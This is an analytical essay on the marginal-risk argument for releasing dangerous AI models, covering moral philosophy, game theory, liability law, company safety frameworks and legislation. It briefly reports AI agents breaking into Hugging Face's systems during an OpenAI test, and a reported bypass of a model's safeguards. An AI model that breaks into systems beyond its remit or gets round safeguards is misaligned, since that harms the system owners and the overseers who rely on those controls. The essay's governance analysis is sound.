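People who disagree often feel that they shouldn't take part in something bad even if it will happen anyway. Glover named this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave man can let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that one person's refusal to take part can harm others. If withholding a model protects nobody and deprives a clinic of a useful tool, the clinic's patients are worse off so that the developer can have a clear conscience. But the patients lose out only if the new model would do something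 for the clinic that existing models don't.

Fairness is another possible objection. If six people can push a car uphill and eight offer to help, a person who stops pushing makes the work harder for the rest. Glover contrasted this with not voting, which doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. A company that drops expensive safeguards while its competitors keep theirs is more like the person who stops pushing, because it gains customers at the expense of more careful companies. Pomona College adds that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong for people not to do their part, even if nobody else has to work harder.

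### Harm that several people do together

Derek Parfit discussed these problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His best-known example is the Harmless Torturer, which Edmonds (2025) introduces to a general audience in *Thought experiment 11*. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one button makes, but together the torturers cause agony.

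Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the case of two developers with equally dangerous models. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had done wrong. In his view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

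Both gunmen intend to kill, which may explain much of our reaction. A developer is more like a shopkeeper who sells poison without asking questions, next door to another shop that does the same. Most people would still think both shopkeepers should be more careful. Each shopkeeper's carelessness is at most a partial excuse for the other's.

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, doubts that assigning a duty to the group helps. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), he points out that even if a group ought to have acted differently, it isn't clear what follows for each member, especially when a member's own best choice conflicts with the group's duty. He also rejects the idea that each of *n* people is responsible for one *n*th of a harm they cause together, because being part of a harmful group doesn't show that one's own act had any bad results.

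Kagan thinks that individuals usually make a difference. He imagines thousands of factories that spread poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one of them. Each owner says that a single molecule is harmless, yet people fall ill. Kagan argues that some contribution must take the total past a point where things get worse, so every contribution has at least a small chance of doing so. *What Is the Point of Helping?* discusses Parfit's case of many people who could each give a little water to the wounded. It calls Kagan's approach untenable, citing an earlier paper by the philosopher Julia Nefsky. Nefsky objected that such a point may not exist, since each small addition might leave people feeling exactly the same.

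That objection seems weaker for attacks than for pain or thirst. An attack either succeeds or fails, so some amount of extra help must be enough to turn a failure into a success. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that a release turned a failed attack into one that killed a million people, the release would cause 100 deaths in expectation. A developer that says its model makes "no difference" therefore needs to be extremely confident, which few developers could be.

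### When both developers use the argument

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes the general problem that enough people making a certain choice could avoid or reduce serious harm, yet no single person's choice seems to make a difference. Critics of marginal risk make a practical version of this point. They argue that developers ought to agree not to build or release systems that are too dangerous, and that judging each developer only by its own contribution makes such an agreement harder.

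*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 philosophy blog post, argues convincingly that if everyone else is determined and certain to cause the harm, it would be delusional for one person to "cooperate" alone, and the fault lies with the others. It adds that a moral theory has a problem only if people who all follow it successfully can together cause the harm.

Developers can do that with premise 3. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and neither has released one yet. One release causes 100 units of harm, and a second adds no more. Each release also brings 1 unit of benefit. The table shows the total effect on everyone.

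| | Second developer withholds | Second developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer withholds** | 0 | −99 |
| **First developer releases** | −99 | −98 |

If each developer expects the other to release, each can reason that its own release will improve the result from −99 to −98. Both then release, and the world is 98 units worse off than if neither had, even though both assessed their own marginal risk correctly.

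A developer is rarely certain what its competitor will do. Let *p* be the probability that the other developer will release whatever this one does. Releasing brings 1 unit of benefit, and causes 100 units of harm if the other developer would have held back:

expected gain from release = 1 − 100 × (1 − *p*)

The expected net benefit of going first is positive only if *p* is above 0.99. A developer that was 90 per cent sure its competitor would release would still cause 9 units of expected net harm by going first. When the potential harm is much larger than the benefit, a developer must be almost certain that someone else would release before this argument can justify its own release.

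Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, so developers that cared about everyone's welfare would mainly need a way to check on each other. Trust won't help if developers care only about profit and other people bear all the harm, which economists call an externality. An agreement to wait would then only cost the developers money, so it would take penalties or binding rules to stop them from releasing. If the danger is human extinction, however, even a selfish developer has a strong reason to cooperate, because it would be among the victims.

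The argument for cooperation is much weaker once a competitor has published its weights, because no agreement can undo the release and *p* in the formula is 1. Two developers that haven't released their models can still agree to wait, and a company with a closed-weight model can still withdraw it or improve its safeguards.

Promises are another reason not to judge each release separately. Krueger is an AI professor who founded Evitable, a group that wants to end the race to superintelligence. He guesses that most people understood Anthropic's policy on dangerous systems as "we won't do this", not as "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". If he is right, a company may owe it to them to keep such a commitment even when breaking it would add little risk. A promise that lapses as soon as a competitor behaves badly also gives other companies less reason to hold back.

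### Railways and airlines

A developer that matches a competitor's model might claim that it is only following GAMAB, the European transport rule that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the state of the art.

The comparison with GAMAB is less favourable to developers than it looks. GAMAB's standard is the state of the art, whereas a developer that lowers its safeguards to match a careless competitor adopts a standard closer to the worst current practice. GAMAB also doesn't limit the total number of accidents. If a country builds ten new lines that are each as safe as the old ones, more people may die on the railways. An increase like this is easier to accept for trains than for pandemics, because train passengers get the benefit and might otherwise have travelled by car, whereas a pandemic would kill people who never used the model.

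Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. They are surely right, but an airline's accidents add to the total number of deaths, since its passengers would not otherwise have died on the rival's planes. The airline is therefore a good comparison for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but a poor one for a model that a criminal could easily replace. Shops that sell poison are a closer comparison for that kind of misuse. We don't normally let one shop ignore the rules on dangerous goods just because the shop next door does, partly because the rules only work if they are enforced against both.

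### Liability when several parties cause the harm

To decide whether a defendant caused an injury, courts usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If so, the defendant normally isn't liable. This test resembles premise 1, and it gives strange results when more than one party has done enough to cause the harm. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each can avoid liability under the test because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway.

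Williams and colleagues describe a similar case with asbestos. A worker is employed at five mines over his career, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two would be enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. He would have avoided the disease only if at least four of the mines had protected him, so each company can say that its own failure made no difference. Some courts would still hold every company liable, because otherwise the worker could get no compensation from the companies that together made him ill.

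Real asbestos cases often raise a different problem, because nobody can prove whose asbestos caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, allowed workers with mesothelioma to recover damages from employers that had negligently exposed them, even though the workers couldn't show which exposure was responsible. It was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. An AI developer could face either problem, since two models might each have been sufficient for an attack, or investigators might be unable to tell which one the attacker used.

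The asbestos cases don't show that courts would hold AI developers liable for misuse. A mine exposes its own workers, whereas a criminal chooses to misuse a model, and a court might hold the criminal responsible. A developer could also argue that it wasn't negligent to publish a model much like those already available. The parallel is closer when several models contribute to one person's injury, as in Williams and colleagues' example of sexual images made without consent.

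They think a developer would be in a particularly weak position if it had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards against it, and then weakened them because a competitor had none. It could hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm, since its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it did.

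## What do company safety policies and laws allow?

AI developers themselves wrote most of the rules on how they may respond to a careless competitor. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for their most capable models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

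The six companies make the comparison at different points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first decide how dangerous their own model is, and may then relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other available tools while they are still deciding whether the model counts as dangerous. Making the comparison earlier can leave the public knowing less, because a company that concludes its model never reached the threshold has no relaxed safeguards to explain.

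For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table gives the wording in force in October 2025.

| Company | Policy | What other models can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets five conditions |
| Anthropic | October 2024 to February 2026 | The safeguards it requires | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
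| Anthropic | February 2026 | Whether it delays a model | It no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security for model weights | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | The harm could occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Current tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help |
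| Amazon | February 2025 | Whether a model reaches a threshold | Public research or existing tools already give similar help |

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The version of April 2025 has a section headed "Marginal risk", which applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability (Critical is OpenAI's top threshold) without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasoned that such a system could significantly raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could still achieve. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires, on five conditions:

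1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to support the claim that they are more protective.

The permission covers only the risk area in which the competitor lacks safeguards. A rival's unprotected hacking model would not allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards against biological weapons. The thresholds also stay the same, so OpenAI would still have to classify its model as High even if it applied weaker safeguards.

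*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new framework, described the trigger as another developer *releasing* a high-risk system. The framework itself is broader and only requires a rival to develop one. But criminals can't switch to a model that nobody outside the rival company can use, unless they steal it, so OpenAI would struggle to show in such a case that overall risk would stay the same.

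The strength of OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor depends entirely on the competitor's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at some kind of misuse, and the competitor's stop 20 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 21 per cent and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but companies don't yet seem able to estimate overall risk reliably, and OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

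If the rival's model is open-weight, users can remove most of its safeguards, so OpenAI could be more protective just by monitoring the users of a closed-weight model. If OpenAI responded by publishing the weights of its own High model, users could remove that model's safeguards too, and OpenAI would find it hard to claim to still be more protective. Read literally, the clause might therefore let OpenAI relax ChatGPT's refusals because of an open-weight rival, but not publish an equally dangerous open-weight model. It would have been little use for gpt-oss if that model had tested above High.

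OpenAI may also be able to get a similar result without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models, and the five conditions don't apply to that judgement. The group could accept weaker safeguards partly because rivals have worse ones, and OpenAI would not have to announce this as an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it.

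Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. One reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better structured than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". This is a problem for the competitor clause too, because if OpenAI hasn't said how well its safeguards must work, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has lowered the requirement.

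In OpenAI's defence, if a company would drop expensive safeguards under enough pressure anyway, the public is better off when the company writes down the conditions for doing so in advance. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most valuable part, because it gives governments and other developers a chance to object.

#### A revision under way

OpenAI has been revising the framework since the summer of 2026. During a test in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that would build on the current framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging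 Face* (2026) that the rewrite was in progress.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing certain training runs, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its *Preparedness Framework* by the end of November, so the April 2025 competitor clause is probably still in force.

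OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, has a stricter rule on deployment. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. The rule makes no exception based on what competitors do, although OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### How Anthropic's exception grew

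Anthropic's September 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities. It would have loosened its restrictions to defend people against the bad actor, not because its own contribution to the risk was small.

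Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024 and kept it in the May 2025 version. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or would imminently do so, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's reasoning that in this case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

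This was looser than OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has to assess whether overall risk would rise, whereas Anthropic assumed in its policy that its own contribution would be small. Anthropic also didn't promise to remain more protective than the other developer, and it could act before the other developer had passed the threshold. Yet Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and that summary didn't mention the exception.

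#### Version 3.0

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay a model as needed, but only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", according to the text quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

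Anthropic also has a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and it aims to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. So its commitments depend on the competition:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed.
- If its competitors are meeting the recommendations, it aims to meet them too.
- If competitors are close behind and Anthropic can't be confident about their safeguards, neither promise applies. It still has to carry out the plans it has made for itself.

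The last case seems to be the most common. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the leading American companies were often only a few months apart, and that American and Chinese models were generally six to 12 months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. On these estimates, an American developer could rarely be sure of a significant lead over its nearest rival.

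The old exception applied only if another developer was careless. The promise to delay now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so it can lapse even if the nearest competitor is careful. In theory the other promise then applies, but only if Anthropic can be confident about other companies' safeguards, which is hard to establish from outside.

Anthropic has kept some of its unconditional plans. For each threshold, version 3.4 of its safety policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for everyone. The two are similar for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

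Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ more for models that could replace the few specialists able to develop *new* chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round a developer's safeguards reliably or cause catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to apply its current level of protection to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats, and share with policymakers ideas for detecting them. This could leave a large gap between what it thinks the industry needs and what it will do alone.

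Anthropic judges whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so competitors don't affect that judgment, though they do affect what Anthropic commits to do about a dangerous model.

#### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies each act sensibly but together produce a bad result. The total risk from all developers is what matters for society. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

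This argument differs from marginal risk because Anthropic claims that *pausing* might make things worse. If so, that could justify going ahead even with a model that adds considerable risk, but Anthropic would have to show that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of AI development.

Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Preparing for it is reasonable, but Anthropic had already added an exception for reckless competitors in October 2024. In explaining the new policy, Anthropic overlooks that exception and describes the previous version as committing it to acceptable levels of absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did.

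Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. In his view, they spent years stalling regulation, and the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. He thinks all the AI companies give in to the incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked so much about safety.

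Anthropic would presumably agree with Tegmark about the remedy, though this doesn't answer his complaint about the past. The company writes in the policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

Commenters in a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also disagreed over whether anyone had promised to stop AI development even if others continued. They went back to an earlier piece about such commitments, which described delaying development "if needed" until protections were ready. One commenter thought it would be weird if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same piece discussed "escape clauses" and the difficulty of enforcing commitments on everyone.

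Anthropic's policy has included some exception from the start, in 2023. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and went further in 2026, so people who relied on the original wording have some reason to feel let down. The revisions since then seem smaller. Anthropic described the changes to the policy's text in version 3.1, from April 2026, as minor clarifications.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

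Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, didn't mention competitors' models. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept some of the idea, writing that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

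The September version also lets Google DeepMind lower the recommended security around a model's weights if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

This is the easiest of the competitor clauses to defend, at least when the other model is open-weight, because people can download that model instead of stealing Google's. It is less convincing when the other model is closed-weight but poorly secured, because a thief would still have to break in to get it, and its developer might soon fix the weaknesses.

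Even if only one popular chatbot refuses a request, it still stops people who don't know about the alternatives, so the broader claim that safeguards achieve little unless everyone adopts them is too strong when applied to refusals.

### Thresholds that already include other models

Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Like the legal but-for test, this test excuses two companies that publish equally dangerous models, because neither model uniquely enables the scenario.

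The test also works poorly when the risk is a matter of probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 10 to 40 per cent, it would be responsible for three quarters of the risk, but an attack could still occur without it. Meta's definition might not cover this model if read strictly. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so the company may well interpret it more sensibly. They also note that Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below the critical threshold. A finding that a model isn't unique could therefore be very useful to Meta.

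Microsoft first tests what its model can do, then considers the results along with other factors, including possible safeguards, social conditions that affect whether harm would occur, and the uplift the model gives over currently available tools. This is more flexible than Meta's test because Microsoft can treat a model as dangerous even if a similar one exists. But it is harder to check, since an outsider would need to know how much weight Microsoft gave to the existing model.

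Amazon applies its test of material uplift over existing tools to hacking as well as to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear from the wording whether open-weight models count as existing tools. If they do, a new model could be far more helpful than a search engine without crossing the threshold, as long as it was no better than a popular open-weight model.

### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

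Outsiders could easily tell if OpenAI used its clause, because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment. OpenAI didn't use the clause to release gpt-oss, because it judged the model to be below its High threshold. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a company using a comparison built into its thresholds. If Meta or Amazon decided that its model was acceptable because of a rival's model, the public might learn only that the model had not reached the threshold.

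In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down instead. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company added that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A developer without that knowledge couldn't rigorously confirm that a rival is less careful, as OpenAI's own clause requires, so it would have to hold back under that clause too.

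Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and security and denied that an incident had prompted it. He left open a further delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival.

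These decisions are some evidence that a company can slow down without regulation, contrary to what Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both suggested earlier in the year. But a six-week delay is short, and OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents. Both companies now want common rules. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep developing better models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

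The disadvantage can be substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. A company would have a strong financial reason to use a competitor clause if it could show that a competitor with an equally dangerous model did no monitoring.

### Where the law allows a comparison

The laws are narrower than the company policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice published in July 2025. Commitment 6 of the Code covers security measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft. It exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available for download.

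The reasoning is the same as Google DeepMind's, but the exemption is stricter. The other model has to be open-weight, so a developer can't cite a competitor that secures its weights poorly. The new model also has to be inferior to the other model, not just similar.

Williams and colleagues think the Code lets developers use open models as a comparison for security, but find it less clear whether developers may use competitors' models in the same way for safety measures, which the Code covers separately. The Code does allow less testing for a model that is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. But the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so a rival's dangerous and poorly protected model would not qualify.

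#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, concerns risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount information that is already in a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from another foundation model, such as DeepSeek's.

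This exclusion is in effect a pre-AI baseline, and it covers only information. If a model breaks into a hospital's network by itself, it is acting rather than providing information, so the developer couldn't rely on the exclusion by showing that the techniques were in a manual.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain material changes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, and developers still largely decide what to put in the framework. A company might therefore include a competitor clause, lower its safeguards once the conditions it chose were met, and still comply with its own framework.

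OpenAI and Anthropic both use documents other than their main voluntary policies to address California's SB 53. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law, but its competitor clause is in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also addresses the law's definitions in separate documents. It is therefore uncertain whether either company could cite its competitor clause to a Californian regulator, or whether a regulator could penalise it for ignoring the clause's conditions.

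New York came closer to directly limiting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A developer could have argued that a small addition to an existing risk was reasonable, and the state could have replied that another company taking the same risk didn't make it reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

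#### The export rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule didn't control open-weight models, or closed-weight models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the limit would rise as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to start complying with most of it.

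As with Commitment 6, the comparison made sense because the rule governed who could obtain a model's weights. Stopping a foreign company from buying one model does little good if it can download a better one. But any developer in the world could have loosened American controls by publishing a stronger open-weight model, leaving the government with fewer models under control just as more powerful ones became available to everyone.

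Under both rules, a comparison with open-weight models affects only how closely a developer must guard its weights. The developer must still prevent misuse by its customers.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted a model that was already on the market, and a critic cited the availability of similar models to argue against the government. The opinion article *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes the events. Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, which could write complex code and find software flaws with little prompting. Days later, the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everybody. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6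 models at the government's request.

The government had lifted the restrictions by mid-July, but according to Bailey it gave no official reason for imposing or lifting them. Anonymous officials and other supporters of the administration suggested that Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bailey objected that less capable models, publicly available since October 2025, had the same weakness. He thought the government couldn't tell a new danger from "an old vulnerability in a more powerful wrapper".

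If Bailey is right about the older models, the government should have explained why it restricted only the new one, but his point doesn't show that the restriction was useless. The danger of bypassing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can then do. Suppose the same trick works on both an old model and a new one, and the old model can then carry out 5 per cent of a set of attacks while the new one can carry out 30 per cent. The new model still adds 25 percentage points. To show that the restriction was useless, critics would need to show that the older models were about as good at the harmful tasks, and Bailey himself calls them weaker.

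The order's use of nationality is harder to defend, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the ban, much of the problem would have remained. The government may have had a reason connected with foreign intelligence services, but nobody outside it could judge that reason without an explanation.

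Bailey wants a scale for scoring model risks, with a set response for each level of severity and clear rules about who decides, on what evidence and with how much notice. He says Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already proposed a scoring method. He also wants a national standard for independent audits, and reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models.

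The government would still have to decide whether such a scale should score everything a model can do or only what it adds to the models already available.

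## How do small increases in risk add up, and what could limit them?

A government or company that judges each model only by what it adds can approve a long series of releases without ever considering the total. Suppose a new model passes if it exceeds the best available one by no more than a tolerance, *d*, on some measure of dangerous ability. Once it is out, it becomes the best available model, and the next developer compares its own model with that one. If the best level at the start is L₀, then after *n* releases the level can be as high as:

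Lₙ = L₀ + n × d

Every release has passed, but nothing in the rule limits *n*, so nothing limits the total.

As an invented example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test, models become dangerous at 80, and the tolerance is 3.

| Release | Highest score that passes | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 69 | 3 | 9 |
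| 4 | 72 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 78 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 81 | 3 | 21 |

The seventh release takes the level past 80, yet its developer can truthfully say that it added no more than the first. With a tolerance of 1, the level would still pass 80, but not until the twenty-first release.

If the tolerance is a percentage, each allowed increase is larger than the last. At 5 per cent per release, the sixth model would pass 80 (60 × 1.05⁶ ≈ 80.4). On a scale with no maximum, risk could reach 159 after 20 releases, compared with 120 under a fixed tolerance of 3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially. That is right if developers set the tolerance as a percentage, but a fixed tolerance produces linear growth.

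The formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because many releases won't use up the tolerance and some will be less capable than the best available model. Equal increases in test score can also add different amounts of risk. If 80 is the score at which a model enables a novice to finish a task alone, the step from 77 to 80 matters far more than the step from 60 to 63.

### Steps too small to measure

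A developer may not notice a step of 3 points. If the test has 200 independent questions and the models get about 60 per cent right, the margin of error on the difference between two models is nearly 10 points at the usual 95 per cent level. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 questions.

If the developer releases any model that shows "no significant difference" from the best available one, it in effect tolerates increases of close to 10 points, whatever its policy states. A model that was truly 10 points better would still show no significant difference nearly half the time, and two such releases would raise the level from 60 to 80. Worse tests miss larger increases, so a developer that wants its models to pass has little reason to pay for a better test.

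Using the best of several uncertain scores as the baseline adds another error. Suppose five existing models all have a true score of 60, each takes the test once, and their errors are independent. The highest of their measured scores will average about 64. A new model with a true score of 67 will then tend to look only 3 points better than the best existing model, although it is 7 points better.

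Developers can partly solve this by also comparing each new model with the first in the series. After four steps of 3 points, the difference is 12 points, which the 200-question test would probably detect. The comparison takes little work if the developer has kept the old model and the test hasn't become too easy.

Open weights make such errors permanent. Suppose researchers discover, when the best model is at 78, that the dangerous level was 75 all along. The open-weight models will remain available and will still set the baseline for later releases. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects basing an open-weight release on a comparison with the developer's previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, as long as this isn't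 the only comparison.

Each release changes the baseline for the next, which explains how one small increase in risk can lead to another. People often dismiss slippery slope arguments because they lack such an explanation. Measuring how far developers have actually moved requires evidence as well as arithmetic.

### Smaller steps and more developers

Critics of marginal risk argue that a developer can get round the test by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. Suppose a company has a model with a risk score of 72 when the baseline is 60 and the tolerance is 3. It can't release that model directly, but it can release versions at 63, 66, 69 and 72, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If it does this within a month, the limit achieves almost nothing, whereas over two years defenders have time to prepare and everyone can learn from the weaker versions. A limit on the size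 of each step is therefore useful only with a limit on how quickly steps follow one another. The critics said such a limit was possible, but they hadn't seen anybody propose one.

Risk can also grow faster when there are more developers. In the critics' example, ten companies each increase the risk by 1 per cent in a month, for a total of about 10 per cent. Whether the increases add up this way depends on the harm. If ten companies publish models on the same day that are each 1 point better than the same baseline, the best available capability rises by 1 point. It rises by 10 only if they release one after another, each using the previous release as its baseline. The risk of accidents adds up even if the companies release simultaneously.

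Several models could each stay below a threshold for "net new" harm and still add a lot of risk together. Alaga and Chen warn of this build-up in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". The forum has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since a stricter rule would constrain its own members.

### How safeguards can erode

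Safeguards can also weaken gradually through repeated comparisons. Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one company's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards, from a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small reductions accumulate unnoticed.

To see how a sudden collapse might work, suppose five companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year and block 90 of them, so 50 attempts succeed in total. One company then cuts its safeguards and blocks only 20, which adds 70 successful attempts and raises the total to 120. If the other four respond by blocking only 25 each, they still block more than the first company, but together they add another 260 successful attempts and raise the total to 380.

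This assumes that people who want to misuse a model stay with the service they know. If all 500 attempts had moved to the careless company, 400 would already have succeeded, and the other four companies' safeguards would have made little difference.

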